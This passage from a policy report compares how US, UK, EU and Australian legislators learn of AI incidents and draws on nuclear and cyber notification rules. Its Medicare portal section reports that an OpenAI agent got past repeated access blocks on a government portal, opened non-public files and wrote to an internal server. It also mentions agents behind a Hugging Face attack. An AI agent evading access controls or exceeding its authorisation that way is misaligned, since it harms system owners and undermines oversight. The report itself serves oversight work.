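| Public-records exemption | Everything developers supply for CAISI's work | Assessors' material only | Incident reports, internal-use assessments and employee reports |
| Control over publication | Developer must consent | Developer may redact, with reasons | Officials publish only anonymised totals of incidents |
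| Use in regulation | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Legislators' access to one company's incident | Not mentioned | Only if there is an emergency order | At officials' discretion |

#### Consent and regulatory use

Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, nobody could publish information supplied by a developer unless the developer consented. The clause applies equally to a training method and to a warning the developer ignored. It also leaves open whether a test result produced by CAISI staff counts as information the developer supplied. If it does, a developer could stop the public from learning that its model failed a test.

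The same clause bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from using the information to regulate the company's related activities. Suppose a voluntary test shows that a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. If Congress had also passed the FRONTIER Act, the developer could argue that the Secretary of Commerce may not base an emergency order on that result. The ban does encourage developers to volunteer, since a bad result could not lead to a penalty. An exception for emergency orders and congressional oversight would keep most of that encouragement. The draft does preserve reporting duties under other laws, so a developer could not avoid a compulsory report by giving the facts to CAISI first.

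#### The gap in the FRONTIER Act

The public-records exemption in the FRONTIER Act covers only the assessment reports, summaries and supporting material that the Under Secretary receives under the section on independent verification. It does not cover incident reports, which are required by a different section. That section's confidential channel and need-to-know rule would not exempt the reports from FOIA by themselves, because since 2009 a new statute can create an exemption only by citing the relevant paragraph of FOIA, as the AI Security and Innovation Act does.

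The Commerce Department would therefore have to apply FOIA's ordinary exemptions to a request for an incident report. It could probably withhold the technical description as confidential commercial information, but it would have to release any other information it could reasonably separate, perhaps including the date and the developer's name. A reporter might then learn more about an incident from a FOIA request than legislators learn from the yearly report.

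The copies that go to state attorneys general create another gap, because each state has its own public-records law and the FRONTIER Act has no exemption for those copies. California's exemption might not cover them, because SB 53 exempts incident reports submitted to the Office of Emergency Services, not federal reports that the state's attorney general holds.

#### Reasons for redactions

Developers would also publish some documents under the FRONTIER Act, such as the report on each new model. They could redact these only to protect trade secrets, safeguards, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. A developer would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the redacted text for five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The test would be stricter for assessors' reports, where redactions could go no further than reasonably necessary.

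The bill is inconsistent about whether the Under Secretary can see an unredacted version of the yearly audit, in which an outsider checks whether a large developer followed its own safety rules. The general clause on redactions entitles the Under Secretary to an unredacted copy of anything the developer publishes in redacted form, but the clause on audits, which a developer with something to hide would rely on, gives access only to the redacted version.

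### Five companies and three incidents

Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsors the FRONTIER Act, said it would cover only a "handful of companies", Ripon Advance reported. The bill would require the Under Secretary to publish a list of the large developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary posted on the LessWrong forum, calls the list the first federal registry of its kind. Anyone trying to identify a company in the anonymised yearly report would start with that list.

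Suppose the list names five developers: Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm. The yearly report describes three incidents, each at a different developer: a loss of control, a theft of weights from an unreleased model, and a case of deception. Newspapers have already reported that the loss of control happened at Cedar. The table shows how a reader could work out who suffered the theft, assuming each remaining company is equally likely.

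| What the reader knows | Companies left | Chance of guessing correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The public list | 5 | 20% |
| Cedar's incident was the loss of control | 4 | 25% |
| Dogwood and Elm release all their weights as soon as training ends | 2 | 50% |
| Alder had no theft, which its own staff know | 1 | 100% |

The last reader works for a competitor, and is therefore the person Birch most wants to keep its secrets from. Everyone else suspects Alder as much as Birch, so anonymity also harms a company that did nothing wrong.

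Officials could prevent this by removing the type of incident, the status of the model and the number of developers involved. That would leave one sentence in the report, that the Under Secretary reviewed three critical safety incidents. Readers could still attribute one of them to Cedar. But a committee could not tell whether three companies had one incident each or Cedar had all three, and it would not know that someone had stolen a model's weights. Statistical agencies are even stricter about small groups. The agency that runs Medicare generally forbids publishing any count from one to ten people, and a centre that followed that rule could not publish even the total of three.

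Aggregation works well when thousands of organisations report. When only five do, readers could identify the companies from any summary detailed enough to be useful to legislators, so the committees need a version that names them.

### Whether confidentiality buys candour

Companies argue that weak confidentiality protection makes reports less informative, because engineers who expect a report to reach rivals, plaintiffs or the press will write less, and lawyers will remove whatever the law does not require. The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of this argument in Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC (1992). A nuclear industry body had collected frank accounts of safety problems from plant workers and voluntarily shared them with the regulator on condition that they stayed private. The court let the regulator withhold them, partly because disclosure could lead the industry body to stop sharing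 them.

Aviation provides the best-known evidence in the companies' favour. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration set up a scheme for pilots and others to report safety problems. Because people were reluctant to report to the agency that could punish them, NASA took over the reports the next year. NASA removes identifying details, and reporters usually escape penalties for unintentional violations. The scheme has since collected around two million reports. But it protects individuals from punishment as well as from publicity, so its success does not show how much confidentiality contributes. Anonymity is also far easier to provide for its very large pool of reporters than it would be for five AI developers.

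Compulsory schemes that name companies also receive reports. Minnesota has required hospitals to report certain serious errors since 2003. It publishes the totals under each hospital's name, and hospitals still report hundreds of errors a year. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and it publishes the data with the companies' names. Neither scheme shows how many events go unreported.

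The crash reports also show that companies are not always candid. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later paid a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. Cruise had reason to hide the dragging from the regulator whether or not anyone published it, so the case does not prove that publicity encourages omissions, although companies could cite it as proof.

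Overall, the evidence supports protecting voluntary submissions and frank analysis of causes. It gives much less support to hiding a compulsory report's existence, or the company's name, from a committee. Congress could also encourage candour by limiting the legal consequences of an investigation instead of restricting who can see its findings. According to ExecutiveGov, under the ROOT CAUSE Act nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on the new board's findings.

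### Alternatives to anonymity

A public summary with a confidential annex is the best default for reporting incidents to legislators. The summary would give the number and broad types of incident, and the annex would name the companies and describe what happened. The FRONTIER Act already allows a confidential annex to an assessor's report. Unlike a classified annex, a confidential annex would not require a security clearance, so committee aides with technical knowledge could read it. It could still leak, and a company would then have little recourse.

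Delayed naming suits security details because they become less sensitive once the flaw is repaired. The centre could withhold a company's name until the repair was complete or 90 days had passed, whichever came first. Without the 90-day limit, a company could keep its name private by repairing slowly. The FRONTIER Act would similarly delay publicity for emergency orders. The committees would see a provisional order promptly, but the Secretary would have to publish an order only once it was final, which might be weeks later. Delay protects a trade secret much less, because a competitor could still use it on the day it was published.

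If legislators need to examine a trade secret, officials could let them read the document in person without copying it. The FRONTIER Act would let developers impose this condition on outside auditors. But legislators may not accept a reading room as a substitute for disclosure. According to Murray, in *Trump's DOJ could be sued over Epstein files in new House bill*, House Speaker Mike Johnson said in November 2026 that members had been able to read the unredacted files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in a secure room for ten months. The House still voted 419 to 4 to require written reasons for every redaction. Demands from victims and state officials also drove that vote, so it is only weak evidence that members find reading rooms inadequate.

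None of these methods stops a company from labelling an embarrassing fact a trade secret. To prevent that, someone outside the company has to read the withheld text. A simple check is whether competitors publish the same kind of information. In 2025 Tesla withheld the written accounts of its robotaxi crashes from NHTSA's public data as confidential, while its rival Waymo let the agency publish its own. A reviewer could reasonably ask Tesla how publication had harmed Waymo.

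Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review a disputed redaction in an assessor's report. The Under Secretary may not be neutral if the redacted passage shows that officials ignored a warning, so the Government Accountability Office or the Commerce Department's inspector general would be a better choice. Only the Under Secretary, the Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could start a review, so a committee that suspected a company of hiding a mistake would have to persuade one of them to do so.

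## How parliaments outside the United States are informed

A company's redactions matter less if legislators never learn that an incident occurred. The United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia have each set up some way to learn of AI incidents, but as far as public records show, none legally requires officials to tell legislators about one within a set time.

### Ministerial responsibility

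In Britain and Australia, ministers sit in parliament and answer to it for what their departments do. Under this convention, known as ministerial responsibility, officials speak to parliament on the minister's behalf. So if scientists at an AI centre inside a ministry think a model is dangerous, they tell the minister, who normally decides what parliament hears.

The convention has an advantage over the American system because members can question a minister face to face in the chamber. A US cabinet secretary does not sit in Congress and faces questions only at committee hearings. Under the UK's Ministerial Code, a minister who knowingly misleads Parliament is also expected to offer to resign. But members can punish a false answer more easily than silence, because they must know a problem exists before they can ask about it.

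### The AI Security Institute and Parliament

In July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved its UK AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the Prime Minister, according to the government fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. No statute establishes the institute or gives it duties to Parliament, so Burnham could move it without a vote. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that planned legislation would make it an independent body, but no such law followed. Kyle renamed the institute in a speech in Munich on 14 February 2025. He informed Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, of the change in a letter dated ten days later (Kyle, 2025).

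#### Rules for officials

Parliamentary select committees each examine a department or subject. The Cabinet Office guides officials who appear before them through the Osmotherly Rules, which Parliament has never approved. According to the rules, officials give evidence on behalf of ministers and under their direction. The minister decides which official attends, although the presumption is that ministers will agree when a committee asks for someone by name. Officials may explain facts and policies but should not reveal their advice to ministers. A director of the institute could therefore tell a committee that a model had failed a test, but not that the institute had urged the minister to act and the minister had refused.

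In one exception, the most senior official in each UK department answers personally to the Public Accounts Committee for how the department spends its money. If a minister orders spending that the official considers improper, the official must ask for the order in writing, and the department normally publishes it. Parliament could create a similar exception for warnings about dangerous AI models.

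#### Evidence in 2026

Much of what committees have heard about AI has come from ministers. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. In July he and two other ministers appeared at the final session of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

In July, the business committee also asked to meet the institute, but it got no confirmed answer for almost two months, according to a letter from the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*. The institute then proposed a date when Parliament would be in recess. Byrne complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way. The delay may have been due to disorganisation, but the committee had no statutory deadline to enforce.

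The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises on defence against cyberattacks, was quicker. The Treasury Committee's chair wrote to it about frontier AI models on 25 June, and the centre replied three weeks later, according to the committee's *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair* (2026). Other members could not read the reply until the committee published it on 2 September.

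The institute's most important message reached Parliament much faster. On 29 November de Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The next day Burnham described their conclusions to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of select committee chairs, and asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

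The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. None of the US bills would require CAISI's director to give Congress such a judgement within a day. No British law required the equivalent disclosure to Parliament either, and a prime minister who wanted to play down the danger could have kept the letter private.

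#### Information about incidents

The government has said less about how it learns of incidents. In March 2026 a member asked how the institute systematically received information about AI incidents in critical national infrastructure. Narayan replied nine days later, describing close collaboration with developers but naming no reporting channel (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). After the Hugging Face breach, Onwurah asked Narayan in a letter dated 4 September what reporting requirements applied and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

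Three days later Narayan made a written statement to both Houses, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), which described the summer's incidents but no duty on developers to report them. It came 48 days after OpenAI's public admission, though Parliament was in recess for much of that time. One of the incidents was at the AI Security Institute, which had halted the relevant work, investigated and published its findings. Narayan told members that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented all the incidents. Read literally, this criticises his own institute, though he did not say so. A minister has a reason to be gentle when reporting a failure in a body he answers for, so members would benefit from an outside check, perhaps by the National Audit Office, which audits government for Parliament.

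#### Published evaluations

Members can also read the institute's published research without waiting for a minister to agree to a hearing. In January, when asked about the risks of AI, Narayan pointed to an assessment the institute had recently published. But this research mainly covers what models can do, and only for models the institute has been able to test.

Developers choose whether to give the institute early access. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September Anthropic reportedly declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 in advance, although similar US organisations had access (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times).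 The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, has called for a regulator that could compel access (MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026).

The institute is also close to the people who set AI policy. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, advises the AI Taskforce, which drives the government's overall AI strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This may help the institute's warnings reach ministers, but it makes it harder for Parliament to treat it as an independent critic of the strategy.

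In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a larger change, calling for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee had heard from regulators in February, and at least 13 UK regulators have responsibilities for AI but none specialises in it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Such a bill could require the new regulator to report directly to Parliament, as the Data Protection Act 2018 required of the Information Commissioner. The government has not committed to one. In October Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

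### The Intelligence and Security Committee

The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee sees secret intelligence that ordinary select committees normally do not. Its nine members come from both Houses, and under the Justice and Security Act 2013 they oversee MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, so the committee can ask what the centre knows about attacks that use AI.

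It is less clear whether the committee oversees the AI Security Institute. A memorandum between the committee and the Prime Minister lists the other government units that the committee oversees. The original 2013 memorandum predates the institute and covers only certain parts of the Cabinet Office, so the institute's move to the Cabinet Office did not by itself bring it under the committee's oversight.

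The committee has complained for years that governments were giving security work to units it could not oversee, such as the Investment Security Unit, which screens foreign takeovers. In 2021 the Lords voted to require reports to the committee on this unit's work, but the government had the Commons remove the clause. A secret finding by the AI Security Institute could also escape parliamentary oversight, because the committees that scrutinise AI policy lack routine access to secret material and the committee with access may lack the remit.

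The committee has had trouble getting access even on subjects within its remit. In 2018 it ended an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees early because the government would not let it question the intelligence officers it wanted to. The Prime Minister can also keep sensitive material out of the committee's reports. Boris Johnson received its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the committee could not publish it until July 2020, after an election and a long delay in appointing new members. In May 2025 its chair, Lord Beamish, warned that a staff shortage threatened its work. He also objected that the committee depended on the Cabinet Office, part of which it oversees, for its staff.

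### The European Union's reporting route

A member of the European Commission, the EU's executive, speaks for its AI Office in the European Parliament. Unlike the British institute, the office has a legal right to be told about serious incidents.

The AI Act of 2024 places this duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The provider must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. A serious incident must involve harm:

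- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under this definition, as in California, a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone would probably not count. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, goes further. Companies that sign it promise a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of weights), ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious harm. They also promise updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

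OpenAI signed the code. If the Hugging Face attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the company's first report was due by 25 July, five days after it traced the attack to its agents, and an update was due by 22 August if the case was still open. The AI Office could then demand documents, test the model itself or require the company to restrict it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers of these models. CAISI has none of these powers. No step in the EU process requires anyone to tell the European Parliament.

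#### What the European Parliament receives

The Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to send Parliament several evaluations. The Commission must review the lists of banned and high-risk uses of AI every year. By August 2028 it must report on whether the AI Office has sufficient powers, and by August 2029 on the Act as a whole. None of these reports is required to count or describe incidents, so the report on the AI Office could arrive two years after the Hugging Face attack and not mention it.

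Members can learn more by sending the Commission written questions, which it must answer. Parliament's rules allow three weeks for a priority question. Committees can also invite Commission officials to hearings. The committees on the internal market and civil liberties have a joint working group that follows how the Commission applies the Act, which lets a few members build up expertise and notice when an official's answer has changed. These methods work better for incidents that the press has already reported.

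Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests. Unlike US public-records law, it contains no exception for legislators. Members may still have some access, since a 2010 agreement between the Parliament and the Commission lets some of them read confidential Commission documents under secure conditions. But if a member asked an official in public about one company's incident report, the official could cite Article 78 and decline to answer.

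### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. On 18 June it got past repeated blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, but is not known to have opened personal records, according to the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia*.

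OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by writing to a public email address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach less than two weeks before a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, so no earlier than 23 September. The exact day in August when OpenAI learned of the breach is not public, so some intervals below are ranges.

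| Interval | Days | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to discovery by OpenAI | 44 to 74 | Better monitoring |
| Discovery to the email | 10 to 40 | A reporting duty on developers |
| Email to public disclosure | At least 13 | A briefing duty on government |
| Public disclosure to hearing | At most 13 | A faster committee |

The email came 84 days after the breach, and the hearing 110 days after it. A briefing duty on the government could have affected only the 26 days between the email and the hearing. If officials had been required to notify parliament within 48 hours of the email, legislators would have heard by 12 September, at least 11 days before Albanese's announcement. Public accounts do not mention any earlier private notice to legislators.

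A reporting duty on OpenAI could have saved more time. A 72-hour deadline like the one in the FRONTIER Act would have required the company to write to the government between 4 August and 3 September, depending on when it discovered the breach, which is 7 to 37 days earlier than it did. Neither duty would have made OpenAI notice the breach sooner. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

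A duty on government would also depend on the agency that first receives the news. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that, according to Kwon, OpenAI's staff treated the breach as a technical matter and contacted technical staff instead of ministers. If a briefing deadline ran from the day a minister learned of an incident, an unread email could delay it indefinitely. Services Australia, which operates the portal, has a poor record with deadlines. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that auditors found it had notified the privacy regulator of 117 of 165 notifiable data breaches 50 or more days after learning of them. Fifty days from OpenAI's email would have been 30 October, more than three weeks after the hearing.

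The hearing itself was useful. Kwon apologised to the 12-member committee and said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts before speaking to those affected. The company now believes it is "better to inform even with partial information", he said. The week before, it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. OpenAI also told the committee it would welcome mandatory reporting, which the government is considering.

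### Comparison with a statutory US duty

The last column of this table assumes that Congress passes Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act as introduced.

| | UK | EU | Australia | US under Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | One day for the November letter; 48 days for the summer's incidents | No deadline for telling Parliament | At least 13 days in the Medicare case | 48 hours for imminent or ongoing risks |
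| Candour | Frank when the Prime Minister wishes | Limited by Article 78 | Frank in public, after the news broke | Untested; ten recipients, no set form |
| Independence | Ministers direct officials' evidence | The Commission speaks for the AI Office | Ministers answer for agencies | The Commerce Secretary sends the notice |
| Power to compel evidence | Wide in theory, with weak penalties | None over company executives | Summons, but not for people abroad | Committee subpoenas, which already exist |

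Moran's bill has the clearest advantage on speed, because its deadline would apply even when the news embarrassed the government. But the Secretary's notice would go to only ten people, whereas Narayan's statement went to every member of both Houses and to the public.

A statute can require officials to report on listed subjects by a set date, but it cannot easily make them frank. The British directors' letter was franker than anything the pending US bills would require, partly because the directors were advising a prime minister who wanted to act. Kwon spoke openly when the breach was already front-page news and his company needed to repair relations with a government. Neither case shows how an official would describe an incident that ministers hoped to keep quiet.

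None of the four arrangements lets the centre's experts speak independently. A direct duty on CAISI's director would depart further from British practice than from American practice, because Congress already lets some officials bypass White House clearance.

British committees can summon people and documents but can do little to punish a refusal. Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign, refused to appear before a committee, and in 2019 the Commons found him in contempt but only admonished him. The whole House has more power over a government. In December 2018 it found ministers in contempt for withholding legal advice on Brexit, and they published the advice the next day. The European Parliament cannot compel company executives to attend. In 2024 it withdrew access badges from Amazon's lobbyists after the company declined invitations to discuss working conditions.

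Parliaments outside the United States also have less power to compel testimony, because most of the leading developers are American. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear in Sydney, and an Australian committee cannot enforce a summons against someone in California, whereas a US committee could subpoena him.

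## What nuclear and cybersecurity notification duties show

A subpoena helps a committee only if it already knows about an incident. Congress has long required officials to report incidents to it in two fields. The nuclear regulator has had to report serious radiation events since the 1970s, and since 2014 federal agencies have had to notify committees of a major breach of their computer systems within seven days. Officials still send these reports, but they have overlooked some events for years and wrongly decided that others did not have to be reported.

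### Abnormal occurrences

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates civilian reactors and many medical and industrial uses of radioactive material. Section 208 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 requires it to report "abnormal occurrences" to Congress. An abnormal occurrence is an unscheduled event that the commission "determines is significant from the standpoint of public health or safety", as quoted in LegalFix's *Abnormal occurrence reports*. The section preserves the courts' power to review that decision. For each event, the report must give the date and place, the nature and probable consequences, the cause, and any action to prevent a recurrence.

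The commission applies the significance test through published criteria. According to NRC's *Abnormal Occurrence Reporting* (2025), they include:

- an unintended dose of 250 millisieverts or more to an adult in a year (five times the normal limit for US radiation workers), or 50 millisieverts to an embryo or fetus
- theft of radioactive material above set amounts
- a reactor event with at least a one in a thousand chance of damaging the core
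- a major deficiency in control or operation that has significant safety implications and needs immediate remedy

Companies and hospitals report many kinds of events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, including instrument faults and departures from normal procedure, and the commission passes only the significant ones to Congress. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would work in roughly the same way.

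The NRC's medical advisers recommended that the commission drop its dose thresholds for medical events and count only radiation injuries, serious health effects and deaths. The commission kept the thresholds. California's SB 53 takes the approach the NRC rejected, since it counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only after someone is hurt.

If the NRC had chosen an injury test, Congress might not have learned of two cases at a Dallas hospital. In September 2025, staff found that three radiation treatments had hit the wrong parts of a patient's brain. The hospital reviewed its records and found that the same thing had happened in February to another patient, who showed no sign of injury. It traced both cases to a software fault and told the manufacturer, according to the draft annual *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences*, which Commissioner Wright approved.

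#### Recent counts

The figures below come from the commission's announcements, NRC (2023) and NRC (2024), and its reports, *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) and *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Abnormal occurrences | Medical events | Events at power reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| 2023 | 11 | 7 | 0 |
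| 2024 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 2025 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 37 | 25 | 0 |

About two-thirds of the events reported to Congress were medical, and none happened at a power reactor, although reactors are what most people worry about in nuclear safety. In fiscal year 2017, all eleven events were medical, according to Occupational Health and Safety's *NRC Issues Report on FY2017 Abnormal Occurrences* (2018).

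The zeros for reactors are informative because the NRC inspects reactors and estimates the chance of core damage after equipment fails. But a problem with a one in two thousand chance of core damage would not have met the reporting criterion, so legislators could not tell from the zeros how many such problems there were. An AI centre would have much less inspection evidence to support a report of no incidents.

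### From a waste bucket to Congress

On 8 April 2025 two workers at Curium, a company that makes radioactive drugs, were cleaning up waste in a confined space at its plant in Noblesville, Indiana. They took a bucket of liquid radioactive waste out of its shielded container, put it on the floor and kept working nearby. When they left about 20 minutes later, their dosimeters showed unusually high radiation doses.

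| Date | Step | Days after the event |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2025 | The workers receive the doses | 0 |
| 9 April 2025 | Curium reports to the NRC | 1 |
| Week of 19 May 2025 | NRC inspectors complete their work at the plant | 41 |
| 5 March 2026 | NRC staff send the draft annual report to the commissioners | 331 |
| 15 April 2026 | The commissioners act on the draft | 372 |
| 16 June 2026 | The NRC issues the final report | 434 |

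The last three dates come from King's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* (2026), the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) and the NRC's own *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* (2026).

Congress originally required these reports every quarter, then made them annual in 1995 in a law that cut back many reporting duties. The annual cycle explains only part of the delay in the Curium case. The fiscal year ended 175 days after the event, and the NRC took another 259 days to issue the report. Sixteen staff members approved the draft before it reached the commissioners. The NRC says it promptly informs Congress of significant events, so some members may have heard about Curium much earlier. However, section 208 sets no deadline for an early notice to Congress.

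The long process did make the information more accurate. Curium estimated that one worker's legs had received a skin dose of 2,400 millisieverts and acknowledged that the figure was overly cautious. The NRC hired its own consultant, and its inspectors concluded that the dose was more likely between 560 and 1,350 millisieverts. They also found six apparent violations, for which the NRC proposed a $72,000 penalty. Legislators received the company's estimate and the regulator's correction together. In an AI briefing, officials could similarly give a developer's figure alongside their own.

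Curium's own estimates fell below the NRC's numerical thresholds, which are 2,500 millisieverts for skin and 250 for the whole body. The worker's whole-body dose was 138 millisieverts. The event reached Congress because the NRC judged it a major deficiency in control or operation. A notification duty that relied only on numerical thresholds, such as 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, would exclude events like this one.

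#### Events the NRC missed

Three of the nine events in the 2025 report dated from 2023, according to the draft that Wright approved. New York State reported one of them as an abnormal occurrence only in June 2025, after updated dose figures showed that it qualified. The NRC overlooked the other two. In July 2023 a hospital in North Kansas City told the NRC that a patient had been pregnant when she received radioactive iodine. A test two days before the treatment had been negative because it was too early to detect the pregnancy. The fetal dose was more than six times the reporting threshold, but NRC staff did not recognise the case as a possible abnormal occurrence until July 2025. The NRC reported the case to Congress more than three years after the treatment.

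The other case the NRC overlooked was a pregnant worker's exposure at an imaging company in Massachusetts in 2023. It did not trigger an immediate notification to NRC staff, and the contractor that runs the NRC's event database did not spot it until January 2026. King attributes the first delay to "staff oversight" and says staff will now search the database frequently for missed events.

Both companies had filed their reports, but the information stayed in a government database because nobody had compared it with the criteria for telling Congress. An AI centre with few staff could easily make the same mistake, particularly if developers sent it many minor reports. The NRC did tell Congress about its error, which a committee might otherwise never have discovered.

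#### The 15-day rule

Under Section 208, the public also does not have to wait for the annual report. The commission must publicise the date, place, nature and probable consequences of an abnormal occurrence as widely as reasonably possible within 15 days of "receiving information" about it, according to Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021). For Curium, 15 days from the company's report would have been 24 April 2025.

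The NRC's 2025 policy statement instead describes a duty to distribute the annual report within 15 days of publishing it to Congress. On that reading, the deadline would not have started until 2026. The NRC also routinely publishes information on individual events, so it may meet the statutory deadline in practice. A committee would still benefit from comparing an agency's description of its duty with the statute every few years.

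### Seven days for a major cyber incident

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 covers the government's own computer systems and those that contractors run for it. An agency must notify Congress within seven days of having "a reasonable basis to conclude" that a major incident has occurred, and must send more information as it emerges. The notice goes to the House committees on oversight, homeland security and science, the Senate committees on homeland security and commerce, and the committees that authorise and fund the agency. This is a much wider group than the ten individuals in Moran's bill.

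The White House budget office, OMB, defines what makes an incident "major", and the affected agency decides whether an incident meets that definition. Under OMB's guidance, an incident is major if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. A breach involving the personal information of 100,000 or more people is automatically major.

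Very few cyber incidents qualify as major. Agencies reported 32,211 incidents of all kinds in fiscal year 2023, up from 29,319 the year before (Livesay, 2024, *OMB details increase in agency cyber incidents in fiscal 2023 FISMA report*). OMB counted 11 of the 2023 incidents as major, or about one in 2,900. It had counted five in fiscal year 2017 and none in 2018. Because these numbers are so small, one agency's decision about one case can visibly change the government's total.

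#### The FDIC's late notice

In October 2015, a departing employee of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) copied files that included more than 10,000 Social Security numbers onto a personal storage device. FDIC officials decided that the incident was not major, partly because they thought the former employee was unlikely to misuse the data.

The FDIC's inspector general disagreed, finding in an audit published in July 2016 that officials had relied on mitigating factors that OMB's guidance did not allow them to consider when deciding whether an incident was major. By 2 December 2015 they had reasonable grounds to call the incident major, so notice to Congress was due on 9 December. The inspector general told the FDIC this on 19 February 2016, and the FDIC notified Congress a week later, 79 days late. It then reviewed other cases and reported several more as major.

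The seven-day deadline did not help because officials had decided it had not started. Moran's bill would give the Secretary of Commerce similar discretion over its 48-hour deadline. The FDIC case came to light because an inspector general had access to the incident file and could reapply the definition. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) or an inspector general would need the same access to check AI briefings.

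Outsiders can also find it hard to tell whether a notice is late. On 8 December 2024 a software supplier told the Treasury that an intruder had used a stolen key to reach Treasury workstations. The department described the intrusion as a major incident in a letter to senators dated 30 December, 22 days later. That would be late if the deadline ran from the supplier's warning, but it may have been on time if the Treasury needed two weeks to conclude that the incident was major. Agencies could settle this by stating in every notice when and why they concluded that an incident was major.

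#### What inspectors general check

Each agency's inspector general or an outside auditor must evaluate the agency's information security programme every year, according to CISA's *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025). The GAO reported that inspectors general rated the programmes of only seven of 23 large civilian agencies as effective for fiscal year 2020. In December 2023, the GAO found that 20 of the 23 had not met OMB's requirements for logging events on their systems. An agency with poor logs may not know that it has a major incident to report.

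These yearly evaluations cover the whole security programme, so an agency could score well despite sending an important notice late. The FDIC's inspector general found the problem by examining individual cases. OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025) requires agencies to provide machine-readable incident data. If an AI centre recorded its dates in the same way, an auditor could check every notice quickly and examine only disputed cases in detail.

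### The 72-hour rule that has not started

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022, is closer to the AI bills because it applies to private companies. A covered company must report a substantial cyber incident to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred. It must report a ransom payment within 24 hours.

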